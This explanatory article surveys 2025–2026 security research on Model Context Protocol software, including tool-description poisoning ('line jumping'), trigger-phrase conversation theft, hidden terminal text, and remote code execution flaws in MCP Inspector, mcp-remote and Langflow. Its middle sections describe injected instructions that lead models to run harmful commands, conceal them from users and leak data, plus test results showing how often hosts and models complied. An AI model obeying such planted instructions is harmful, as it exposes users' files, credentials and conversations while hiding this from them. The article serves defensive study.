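# Security firms' vulnerability findings in MCP servers, clients and tooling

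## How MCP connects AI applications to tools, and who tested it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs another program to search a company's files or open a support ticket. Before MCP, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and service. With MCP, one connector can serve every application that supports the standard. Adoption was fast, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

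MCP software attracts security researchers because it can read files, run commands and hold passwords. Between March and July 2025, five firms (Equixly, Trail of Bits, Backslash Security, Oligo and JFrog) published reports of flaws in it. They examined different parts of the software, so their findings are hard to connect without knowing what happens in an ordinary session.

### One session, from configuration file to answer

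The host is the AI application the person uses, such as Claude Desktop or a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools or data to the host. Despite the name, it is often a small program on the user's own laptop. A client is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients.

To let Claude Desktop look up the weather, for example, a user adds an entry for a weather server to a configuration file. If the server is local, the entry gives the command and arguments that launch it. According to Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security researcher's blog, each time Claude starts, it reads the file, launches the server, fetches the server's tool definitions and inserts them into the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's messages.

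According to the Model Context Protocol project's architecture guide, the client and server begin with a handshake in which they agree on a protocol version and declare their features (the July 2026 specification dropped this step). The client then requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs. The guide's example weather tool requires a location and accepts an optional choice of units. The host combines the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model. All of this can happen before the user asks about the weather, and the descriptions reach the model even if it never calls the tool.

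When the user asks whether to take an umbrella in San Francisco, the model picks the weather tool based on its description and produces a request to call it, with the location filled in. The host intercepts that request and may ask the user to approve it. If the call goes ahead, the server runs the tool and returns a result. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

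Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy and for keeping the full conversation. Each server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. Approval is looser in practice. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that several coding tools, including Cursor, Cline and Windsurf, let users turn on automatic command execution. It also noted that people often consult an assistant about the things they are least able to check.

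An attacker can exploit the session in two ways. First, the model reads text from the server's author, in both tool descriptions and results, and it cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, attackers place instructions in text the model will read in order to make it follow them. Second, the model supplies values to ordinary program code, which may handle them unsafely.

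### Local and remote connections

A host can reach a server in two ways, which MCP calls transports. In the stdio transport (for "standard input and output"), the host starts the server as a process on the user's machine, writes messages to its input and reads replies from its output. Other computers cannot connect to such a server, but Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that it runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's file system and process environment. Unless somebody confines it, a weather tool that needs only a web connection can read whatever the user can read. Wiz's *Research Briefing* compares this to package managers, because installing a local MCP server means running arbitrary code on your machine.

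Some hosts let users install a local server with one click, which made it easy to run a command without seeing it. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that now has final status in the standards process, addresses this. It requires hosts with one-click installation to show the exact command without truncation, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's explicit approval.

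In the HTTP transport, the server usually runs on a cloud platform and answers web requests, and many users can share it. Streamable HTTP has replaced the protocol's original version of this transport, HTTP with Server-Sent Events. A remote server does not automatically get full access to the user's laptop, but it holds whatever its operator has given it, such as a database password or access to a company's cloud account. Anyone who can reach its address can send it requests unless the operator adds a login, and Padilla notes that the specification treats OAuth 2.0, the usual web standard for granting such access, as optional.

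Local servers don't always use stdio. A developer can also run an HTTP server on a laptop, where it has the user's privileges and an open network port. In *Threat Research*, Backslash's survey of public servers, Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025) advise developers to prefer stdio for local tools and, where they must use HTTP, to accept connections only from the same machine.

In early 2025 most hosts could start local servers but could not connect to remote ones. A small program called mcp-remote let them do so. The host launches mcp-remote as if it were a local stdio server, and mcp-remote forwards the host's messages to the remote server over HTTP. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), Cursor, Windsurf and the paid version of Claude Desktop became able to connect to remote servers directly only in the weeks before the report came out in July.

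### Where the flaws sit

The firms found flaws in four places, three inside the MCP session and one outside it. Trail of Bits hid instructions in the tool descriptions sent to the model, a technique it named line jumping. The instructions take effect as soon as the host has listed the tools. JFrog found a flaw in mcp-remote, the program that connects to remote servers, which an attacker can exploit while the connection is still being set up. Equixly and Backslash mostly examined the servers' code, which runs when a call arrives.

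Oligo found a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, the official debugging tool, which developers use to try out a server without a full host. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes the tool's two parts, a web page where the developer clicks through the server's tools and a proxy that connects the page to the server. The proxy is worth attacking because it can start local servers, and therefore programs.

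### The kinds of flaw, and how the industry records them

Three old types of programming error cause most of the vulnerabilities in MCP servers' own code. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated search for exploitable servers, focuses on the same three.

Command injection occurs when a program takes input meant as data and runs it as an operating-system command. For example, a tool might count the words in a file by pasting the file's name into a command line. An attacker can supply a name followed by a separator and a second command, and the machine will run both. If the attacker is on another machine, the result is remote code execution, the ability to run programs of one's choice on someone else's computer.

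Path traversal lets a caller reach files outside the permitted folder. For example, if a note-taking tool is meant to open only files in a "notes" folder but does not check the file names it receives, a caller can include "../", which means "go up one level", and read a shopping list on the desktop.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a server fetch addresses the attacker chooses, including internal ones. For example, a web page summariser running inside an office network might accept the address of the office printer and return the printer's status page to someone who couldn't reach it directly.

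Bad input can reach a server through the model. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only some text that the model processes. The model treats the text as a legitimate request, selects a tool and passes the attacker's value as an argument, so even a stdio server that no outsider can contact may be exploitable. Equixly's *MCP Servers* stresses the more direct route, in which the attacker calls the server without going through a model. That route matters for a server on an open HTTP port, but much less for one that only its host can reach.

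A tool whose advertised purpose is to run any command it receives will also run harmful ones. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools because their authors intended this behaviour. A survey that includes them will report more command injection.

Once a flaw is confirmed, it usually receives a CVE number, which identifies its entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The mcp-remote flaw is CVE-2025-6514, where the first number is a year and the second identifies the entry. Many entries also carry a CVSS score, which grades severity from 0 to 10. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2025-6514*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the factors behind this flaw's score of 9.6. The attack works over a network, is not complex and requires no prior privileges, and if it succeeds it has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The victim does have to connect to the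 attacker's server. Under version 3.1 of the scoring formula, the flaw would score 10 if the victim had to do nothing. The base score doesn't reflect how many people run the software or how often anyone has attacked it, so a flaw scored 9.6 in an obscure program can matter less than one scored 7 in a popular program.

### Reporting a flaw, and telling carelessness from malice

Security researchers generally follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately, give the developer time to fix it, and then publish. Padilla used a 90-day embargo. Oligo reported the Inspector flaw to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. Oligo published on 27 June, when a fixed version was already available.

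This custom works only if the developer responds. Equixly reports that 30% of the development teams it notified acknowledged the problem and released fixes, 45% called the risk "theoretical" or "acceptable", and 25% never replied. The custom also requires a specific program to fix. Line jumping exploits the way hosts pass tool descriptions to models, so no single server author could have fixed it, and Trail of Bits published precautions for users instead of pointing them to a patched version.

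A vulnerable server contains a mistake by its author that a third party can exploit, and better code fixes it. A malicious server is run by the attacker, so the only good response is not to connect to it or to limit what it can do. Naamnih and Ginzburg checked thousands of public servers, which they estimate to be about half of those available, for signs such as backdoors and hidden instructions. They found many that were carelessly built but none that were obviously malicious. This is mildly reassuring, but a competent attacker would try to avoid obvious signs, and a server can change after it is inspected.

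Line jumping requires a malicious server, or one that an attacker has altered. The mcp-remote flaw is in code on the user's side, but the attack comes from the server, which JFrog says may be malicious or hijacked. An attacker on the same local network could also exploit the flaw by tampering with an unencrypted connection to an honest server.

### The five publications and the firms behind them

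- 29 March 2025: Equixly reports command injection, path traversal and SSRF in popular servers.
- 21 to 29 April 2025: Trail of Bits describes line jumping and two extensions of it.
- 25 June 2025: Naamnih and Ginzburg publish Backslash's scan of locally run servers.
- 27 June 2025: Lumelsky publishes Oligo's account of the MCP Inspector flaw.
- 9 July 2025: JFrog discloses the mcp-remote flaw.

Trail of Bits published the two extensions in April 2025. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* appeared on 23 April, and *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, which shows how to make the hidden instructions invisible on screen, appeared on 29 April. On 30 April the firm published *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, which describes MCP software that keeps long-term access keys in unencrypted files, often readable by every account on the machine.

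All five firms earn their revenue from security or from products that include it, and four of them later offered something for MCP. Equixly sells automated penetration testing (simulated attacks on a customer's systems) for the interfaces through which programs communicate. In December 2025, it announced €10 million in new funding (Equixly, 2025). By 2026 it had a paid product for the problem it had described, which Equixly's *MCP Security Testing* (2026) advertises as continuous testing of a customer's MCP servers.

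Backslash sells an application security platform. It used the same post to publish its findings and launch a searchable database of MCP server risks and a free self-assessment tool, which requires registration. TechIntelPro's *Backslash Security Exposes Critical Flaws in MCP Servers* (2025) covered the findings and the launch together.

Trail of Bits is mainly a consultancy. Three months after its first post, it released a free, open-source program that blocks new or altered tool descriptions until the user approves them. It announced the program in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). On its overview page, *Model Context Protocol*, the firm recommends the program as a mitigation for three of the four problems listed, next to a description of its consulting services.

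JFrog sells a platform for storing, checking and distributing software. Eight days after disclosing the mcp-remote flaw, JFrog launched its own MCP server and, in the press release, cited the flaw as a reason to value the server's secure connections. In March 2026 it added a registry that lets companies approve or block MCP servers (JFrog, 2026). Oligo, which sells software that watches for attacks on running applications, is the exception because Lumelsky's post promotes no product specific to MCP, though it ends with an invitation to request a demo.

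This matters more for some findings than for others, and it doesn't make any of them wrong. The maintainers of MCP Inspector and mcp-remote accepted the reports and changed their code, and anyone can compare the versions. Tenable, another security company, also found the Inspector flaw and worked with Anthropic on its disclosure. Readers have to take Equixly's percentages on trust, because the firm, which sells such tests, published neither the number of servers it tested nor their names.

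## Line jumping: instructions hidden in tool descriptions

Line jumping works because the model receives an MCP server's tool descriptions, including any instructions the server's author wrote into them, before the user has asked for or approved anything. Trail of Bits chose the name in its post of 21 April 2025 because the attacker gets in ahead of the security checkpoint.

The firm's example was a tool that supposedly described the user's workstation. According to its description, the user had an obscure operating system, almost identical to Linux, on which every command needed a certain prefix. The description included an innocent, invented meaning for each part of the prefix and an instruction not to mention the prefix to the user. The prefix actually made the user's home folder readable and writable by every account on the machine. The attack worked even if the model never called the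 workstation tool. For example, if the user asked how much disk space was left, the model would add the prefix to an ordinary command and send it to a different tool.

Trail of Bits argues that line jumping breaks two of MCP's security promises. One is that a tool can do harm only when the model calls it, which is why hosts ask for consent before each call. The other is connection isolation, which should prevent servers from communicating with each other and limit the damage any one server can do. A malicious server needs no direct channel to the others, because the model reads its tool descriptions and then carries out the attack with the other servers' tools.

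Trail of Bits slightly overstates the problem when it writes that malicious servers can "completely bypass" user consent. Approval comes too late to keep the instruction away from the model, but the model still needs a tool call to run a command, and a host that requires approval will ask the user about that call. The user can then stop the command if they have not turned on automatic execution and they recognise the prefix as harmful. The claim is stronger for harms that need no tool call. A poisoned description could lead the model to write subtly insecure code or leave out a security warning, and the user would have nothing to approve.

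### Trigger phrases, invisible text and exposed keys

The 23 April post described using the same method to steal conversations. The tool was presented as a spellchecker that also checked compliance. Its description contained an instruction to call it with the entire conversation as input whenever the words "thank you" appeared. The server's operator would then receive the conversation up to that point. Unlike the workstation example, this attack requires a call to the malicious tool, so a careful user could catch it at the approval step.

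The trigger keeps the attack dormant until there is something to steal. Trail of Bits suggested that an attacker could replace "thank you" with a pattern that matches text resembling a bank account number or a cloud access key. The firm expects capable attackers to prefer waiting for such data to taking over the machine immediately, because getting a malicious server installed takes effort and a single researcher who notices it can end the whole operation.

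The 29 April post described ways to hide or fake what the user sees in a text terminal. Terminals interpret certain character sequences as commands to change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Trail of Bits found that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding assistant, did not filter these sequences out of tool descriptions or results. In its test, a tool returned a note about the user's computers, with one sentence in white text on a white background. The hidden sentence gave an attacker's address for downloading Python packages, and Claude Code recommended that address to the user. Other sequences could overwrite an instruction with a fake report of a clean security scan, or display a link whose visible address differs from its real one. The post's examples hide text in a tool's results, but the same method applies to descriptions.

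These posts show that the attacks can work, but none gives a success rate or a vendor's reply. In the first, Trail of Bits refers to several applications and models but names only Claude Desktop, and the second names no application.

The fourth post describes a separate weakness that makes stored credentials easier to steal. Trail of Bits found that every account on a Mac could read Claude Desktop's configuration file, where users often keep access keys for their servers. Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs with the same permissions. Some MCP software also asks users to type keys into the chat, where the trigger-phrase attack could collect them. The firm recommended short-lived OAuth tokens or the encrypted password storage built into Windows and macOS.

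### Earlier work and the case against novelty

Twenty days before the first of these posts, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had described the same weakness as "tool poisoning". The company, which makes security software for AI agents, ran two experiments in Cursor. In the first, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained an instruction to put the user's private login key in an extra text input. Cursor's approval box did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key. In the second, the adding tool's description contained a false rule about a trusted server's email tool, which led Cursor to send the user's emails to the attacker regardless of the recipient the user had specified.

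The email experiment already contains the main idea of line jumping, and Invariant Labs pointed out that the attack works even if the agent never uses the malicious tool. Invariant Labs also described "rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Trail of Bits acknowledged that other researchers spoke of "tool poisoning". It added the trigger phrase, the terminal codes and the argument about the two broken promises.

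Some critics doubted that the problem had much to do with MCP. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, argued that it arises whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text. Even if a WhatsApp server is not malicious, for example, a stranger could send the user a message containing instructions. In a Hacker News thread about a similar warning from the security company CyberArk, several programmers objected that any third-party code carries this risk. Someone replied that people can audit code on their own machine and decide when to update it, but can do neither with a server that somebody else runs.

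The critics are largely right about local servers. A malicious local server already runs with the user's privileges, so its author can have the code read a private key directly, with little need to persuade a model to do it. A remote server has no such access, but a poisoned description gives its operator a way to reach the user's files through the model and the host's own tools. The operator can also change the description at any time after a review.

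### What mcp-context-protector stops

In July 2025, Trail of Bits released mcp-context-protector, a free program that addresses that kind of change. It sits between the host and a server and inspects the messages between them. In its approval step, which Trail of Bits calls trust-on-first-use pinning, the program withholds everything a new server sends until the user has reviewed it. After that, it blocks a single tool if that tool's description changes, and the whole server if the server's general instructions change.

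Pinning stops a server that behaved well at first from sending the model new instructions later. It fails if the user approves a poisoned description at the start, and it doesn't detect new code behind an unchanged description. Trail of Bits also warns of alert fatigue. Some servers change often, and users may stop reading the constant approval requests, so the firm suggests that organisations leave the reviews to security engineers.

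The program can also use a guardrail, separate software that looks for prompt injection. The first release supported Meta's LlamaFirewall. Users can have the guardrail check every tool result, and mcp-context-protector then quarantines suspicious ones until the user releases them. When the user reviews tool descriptions, the guardrail provides an advisory assessment, which may catch instructions that a hurried reader would miss. However, mcp-context-protector doesn't have access to the full conversation, so it can't check whether a tool call fits what the user asked for.

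The program replaces the invisible character that begins each terminal code with the letters "ESC". The terminal then prints the code instead of executing it, and the hidden text appears. The model still receives that text, so the protection depends on someone noticing it. The feature is optional in normal use and automatic during a review. It replaces only that one character, and a commenter in the Hacker News thread noted that many models also read invisible Unicode characters as instructions.

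Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) preceded Trail of Bits here too, announcing a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions on 11 April. Trail of Bits objected that scanning only at installation misses whatever arrives in a later update, though it acknowledged that MCP-Scan could also check live traffic. In April, Trail of Bits had hoped that a future version of MCP might fix the underlying problem. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), an opinion piece by a developer of agent systems, argues that the large July 2026 revision instead shifted security enforcement from the protocol to developers.

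### How often hosts follow poisoned descriptions

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) later measured how often attacks like those demonstrated in the April posts succeed. It tested four hosts with up to three models each, running every combination five times. Descriptions designed to misuse the host's own tools, such as its file reader, worked in all five runs with Claude Sonnet 4 in Cursor and in Claude Desktop, but only once with GPT-4o in Windsurf. Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the instructions as abnormal and still follow them. Pinning descriptions does not block fake error messages in a tool's results, which generally worked better than poisoned descriptions.

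Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested four poisoned tools on seven hosts in November 2025. The tools tried to read secret files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet. "Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limitations.

| Host | Model | Secret files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
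|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
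| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe, and 4 of the unsafe results were in Cursor. Two of the safe results are doubtful. Huang and colleagues marked Gemini CLI and Claude Code as safe from deceptive links because they said terminals cannot show links, but Trail of Bits had described in April how to make links in a terminal.

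The two studies disagree about what protects the user. Li and Gao attribute the outcome mainly to the model, whereas Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more, because they used the same model in every host except Gemini CLI. But the table shows that Cursor, Cline and Langflow also had different set-ups. Huang and colleagues also report that five of the seven hosts did not check descriptions, and they credit several of the safe results to the model's refusal. Claude Desktop's results also suggest that the model matters. Attacks on it succeeded every time with Sonnet 4, but with Sonnet 4.5 it refused to read secret files, although the application may have changed too.

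All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Vendors don't always treat such reports as security matters. Li and Gao told Cursor about a related bug that could make it run the wrong tool when two had the same name, and Cursor classified the bug as a functional issue.

### Poisoned descriptions in public listings and real attacks

A high success rate in a test does not measure how many poisoned servers exist. Li and Gao searched the descriptions of about 31,000 servers listed across four registries, counting some more than once, and flagged 18. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Others, such as an email reader whose description included an instruction to mark messages as handled, only directed the model to another tool.

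The search relied on variants of "ignore previous instruction" and on attention-grabbing tags, so it could miss subtler text such as Trail of Bits' workstation description, which contains neither. Huang and colleagues cite a much higher figure from Hasan and colleagues, who found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. The rates differ almost a hundredfold, which suggests that the studies counted different things, and neither counted attacks. Backslash found no obviously malicious servers in its own scan.

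Attackers can turn an honest listing into a malicious one. Li and Gao found 212 servers whose listings pointed to deleted GitHub accounts and 304 whose listings pointed to renamed ones. In each case, an attacker could register the old account name and put a different server at the listed address.

The best-known malicious MCP server hid its attack in its code rather than its description, so pinning descriptions would not have caught it. In September 2025 a developer copied the official server for Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, records the same change.

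Koi Security, which discovered the package, described it as a tool that had earned developers' trust over fifteen clean versions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer first uploaded it on 15 September and that it had 1,643 downloads in total. OSV listed it as malware on 26 September, so any trust was earned within eleven days. A month later Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, also reported harmful code, this time in three servers in the main Python package library. The servers had about 1,600 downloads between them, and their code gave attackers remote control of the machine.

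Evidence of real attacks through tool descriptions appeared in 2026. Microsoft (2026) wrote that attackers were targeting a growing range of company agents with the techniques Invariant Labs had disclosed. In its example scenario, a finance team connects an outside server to check suppliers' bank details, and an update later poisons a tool description. This general statement and scenario are weaker evidence than a documented case.

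*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reported in August that researchers at Pillar Security had found someone distributing a malicious server through proposed changes to public GitHub projects. The server offers text formatting and summarisation, but after three tool calls it changes the instructions it returns, directing the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history. This shows that attackers are trying the method, though not that it has worked on anyone. Pinning is designed to block this kind of change, while a scan of the descriptions at installation would check only the harmless version.

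## Running an attacker's commands through MCP Inspector and mcp-remote

MCP Inspector and mcp-remote both let attackers run commands on a user's computer without manipulating a language model. Inspector ran whatever command it received in a web request. On Windows, mcp-remote passed text from a remote server to a shell, a program that executes commands. The maintainers fixed both flaws in 2025. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security argued that flaws like Inspector's come from the design of MCP.

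### How a web page could run commands through MCP Inspector

Developers often start Inspector with a command recommended in the quick-start guide for MCP's Python SDK. In Inspector's browser page, they enter the command that launches the server they want to test. The page sends that command to the proxy in a web request, and the proxy runs it as a new process.

Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector's proxy did not check who had sent a request or whether the command would start an MCP server. Tenable sent it a command that just waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. An attacker could use the proxy to run any command that the developer's account could run.

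The most direct way to reach the proxy was over the network, because it accepted connections on every network interface. Anyone on the same office network could send it a command, and so could anyone on the internet if a developer ran Inspector on a public server. Lumelsky found Inspectors exposed this way but didn't say how many.

A remote attacker could reach Inspector's proxy through the developer's browser. If the developer opened a malicious web page while Inspector was running, a script on the page could make the browser send a request to the proxy at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Browsers restrict requests from one site to another unless the receiving program allows them, but Inspector's proxy allowed them from every site. Tenable described using this route to gain remote control of the developer's machine, and wrote that the victim only had to visit the page.

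Lumelsky's version of the attack sends the request to 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1. A request to 0.0.0.0 can reach the sender's own machine, but some browsers failed to treat it as a private address. Lumelsky described this as a 19-year-old flaw that Firefox and Chromium, the basis of Chrome, still had in June 2025. Tenable's attack worked with 127.0.0.1, so using 0.0.0.0 was not essential, but it gave attackers an alternative if a browser blocked requests to 127.0.0.1.

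Both firms also described DNS rebinding, which exploits the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. The malicious page connects to a server through a domain name the attacker owns. The attacker then changes the name's record to point to the victim's own machine, and the page connects again. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the proxy as part of the attacker's site and doesn't apply its restrictions on requests between sites. According to Tenable, whether this works depends on the victim's browser and operating system.

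Google has since made attacks through the browser harder. Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome asks for the user's permission before a public website can contact the user's machine or local network. This doesn't protect people who use an older browser or click "allow" without thinking.

Inspector's own fix, in version 0.14.1, doesn't depend on the browser. By default, the proxy accepts connections only from the same machine, which stops direct attacks over the network. That alone would not stop a malicious page, because the developer's browser is on the same machine, so the proxy also checks each request's originating site and host name and rejects requests from outside sites. This also stops DNS rebinding, because the browser still sends the attacker's host name. Finally, Inspector generates a secret session token when it starts, and the proxy rejects any request without it.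 Developers can turn the token off with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

Lumelsky pointed out that some projects keep their own copy of Inspector, so a developer who updates the main installation to the fixed version may still run a vulnerable copy elsewhere.

### Who found the Inspector flaw

A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, before Oligo did. Lumelsky does not name the researcher, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a vulnerability database entry dated 13 June, credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. Two other researchers, Jaisal and Jorian, also published on the flaw. Tenable later complained that some of the publicity left out its role.

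Oligo and Tenable rate the Inspector flaw's severity at 9.4, while GitLab rates it at 9.6 under version 3.1 of the scoring formula. GitLab's score is based on the same factors that JFrog lists for mcp-remote, so the scores usually given, 9.4 for Inspector and 9.6 for mcp-remote, do not mean that the mcp-remote flaw is worse.

### From a login address to a Windows shell

The mcp-remote flaw is in the step where a user logs in to a remote server. Normally the server provides the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that page in the user's browser. JFrog built a malicious server that exploited this step:

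1. The host starts mcp-remote, which contacts the server listed in the user's configuration file.
2. The server replies that the user must log in, so mcp-remote requests its login details.
3. The server returns a crafted value in place of the login page's address.
4. The sign-in code, which belongs to MCP's official TypeScript software kit, accepts the value because it has the form of an address.
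5. mcp-remote hands the address to a small software package whose job is to open it. On Windows, the package does this by building a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell.
6. PowerShell finds an expression inside the address, evaluates it and so runs the attacker's command.

JFrog needed several attempts to get from step 4 to full control. An address that pointed to a program on the victim's computer opened the Windows calculator, but JFrog could not pass instructions to the program. When the address pointed to a file on another machine, Windows displayed a security warning. An expression inside an ordinary web address could also start a program, but the sign-in code encoded every space, and commands need spaces to separate their parts. JFrog finally found a form of address that preserved the spaces, and in its last test ran a complete command that wrote a text file to the disk.

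On macOS and Linux, mcp-remote opens URLs without a shell. JFrog could still start programs there but had only limited control over their arguments. It thought further research might lead to full control on those systems too.

Because all this happens during connection, the user has no tool call to refuse, and a more cautious model would make no difference.

The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. JFrog also advised users to connect only to servers they trust, and only over HTTPS, whose encryption keeps an attacker on the local network from swapping in a crafted login address. JFrog considered that attack likely inside organisations, because people tend to trust servers on their own network and skip encryption.

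### Downloads and demonstrations mistaken for victims

News coverage of the flaw often cited 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote. This figure doesn't measure the number of users or victims, because one person or automated build and test system may download a package many times. To become a victim, someone had to run an affected version and connect to a malicious server or over a connection that an attacker controlled. JFrog reported no such case.

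The download figure suggests that many people could have been exposed. JFrog noted that Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face all mentioned mcp-remote in their guides to connecting remote servers.

JFrog's wording may have added to the confusion. It wrote that this was the first time anyone had achieved full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario" by having a client connect to an untrusted server. Some retellings described this as a real attack, but JFrog meant that the flaw was in software people used, in a set-up they might have. JFrog used its own server and demonstrated the flaw by opening a calculator and creating a text file.

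### Is launching commands a flaw in MCP itself?

Inspector's proxy could start programs because the stdio transport depends on launching local servers. MCP's official SDKs include a function that does this by running a given command with its arguments. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability".

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the function runs a command without checking that it is for an MCP server. If it isn't, the function returns an error, but only after the command has run. This is harmless when a developer writes the command into the program. But if an application lets its users or a model fill in the command, anyone who can reach that field can run programs on the machine that hosts the application.

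OX found many applications that had made this mistake. It ran commands on six live platforms, made more than 30 disclosures, and obtained at least ten CVE numbers. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four variants:

- Some applications had a settings page where users could enter any command, in some cases without logging in.
- Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building AI agents, allowed only certain commands. OX got past both filters because one of the permitted commands can run other commands supplied as arguments.
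- An attacker could use prompt injection to make a coding assistant add a malicious server to its own configuration file. Windsurf did this without any action by the user, while the other assistants required at least one approval.
- Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote connections on their settings pages, but their servers still accepted local ones. OX edited the request that the page sent and added a command.

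OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine listed it. This result concerns how marketplaces vet submissions rather than the software kits, because a malicious local server could do damage even if the kits checked every command.

The evidence for individual products is stronger than the evidence for the total number of vulnerable instances, which OX puts at "up to 200,000". OX also reports more than 150 million downloads and more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, but does not explain in any of its three accounts how it reached the 200,000 figure. It is more specific about Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, it found 915 public Langflow instances. An application can contain the launching function without letting outsiders choose the command, so a count of MCP installations would greatly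 overstate the number an attacker could take over.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* nonetheless put the 200,000 figure in its headline but left out OX's "up to". Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* said the research was worth reading but the technical finding was narrower than its headline suggests.

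### The arguments for and against changing the software kits

According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), OX raised the issue with Anthropic several times from November 2025. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. OX says Anthropic considers launching a local server in this way a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what users enter. Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with some MCP adapters, but OX considered this inadequate.

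OX's advisory lists other developers besides Anthropic that rejected its reports, including LangChain, NVIDIA and the makers of several coding assistants. Some replied that their products are supposed to let users run code. Others said that they only supply the connection, or that the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

Anthropic has a reasonable case. The function is meant to start programs, and general-purpose programming languages have similar functions. The application can determine whether a command came from the developer or from a stranger on the internet, but the software kit can't. Anthropic took the same approach when it fixed Inspector, leaving the proxy able to launch commands but restricting who could make it do so.

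But OX's advisory lists the Inspector flaw as an example of the same problem, and this is one of the better points in favour of OX's argument. Anthropic's own debugging tool exposed the launching function to strangers. If the protocol's creator can make that mistake, other developers probably will too, and the other cases OX lists suggest that they do. A safer default in the software kits could prevent some of these errors even when developers haven't read the security guidance.

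One of several changes OX proposed was a list of permitted commands, but Flowise and Upsonic already had such lists and OX bypassed both in its tests. A stricter version, in which the developer fixes the complete command and users only choose from a menu, would stop the attack. It would also prevent users from adding servers the developer hadn't anticipated, which is much of MCP's appeal.

OX also suggested a flag that developers would have to set before a program could launch arbitrary commands. The flag would block nothing once set, but it would make the risk hard to overlook. OX's claim that a change to the software kits would "instantly" protect everyone is too strong, since each application would still have to adopt the new version. OX also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it has added detection of this coding pattern to its own products.

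### Langflow as a test of both arguments

Langflow, whose vulnerability reports go to IBM, was one of OX's main examples. By default, it logged in every visitor as an administrator without a password. A stranger could then add an MCP server with any command, and Langflow would run that command. OX reported this on 11 January 2026 and says it received no direct acknowledgement until 18 March.

Langflow has since reported many more flaws in its MCP features. The table shows five of them and how each involved launching local servers.

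| Flaw | Account needed | What went wrong | Did it involve launching a local server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12940 | No | A filter missed three dangerous settings | Yes |
| CVE-2026-17623 | Yes | Langflow did not properly check the server's launch command | Yes |
| CVE-2026-81941 | Yes | Ordinary users could get around two administrator controls | Yes |
| CVE-2026-93680 | No | An earlier fix to automatic login was incomplete | No |
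| CVE-2026-110186 | No | Attackers could run code by way of MCP tool listing | IBM has not said |

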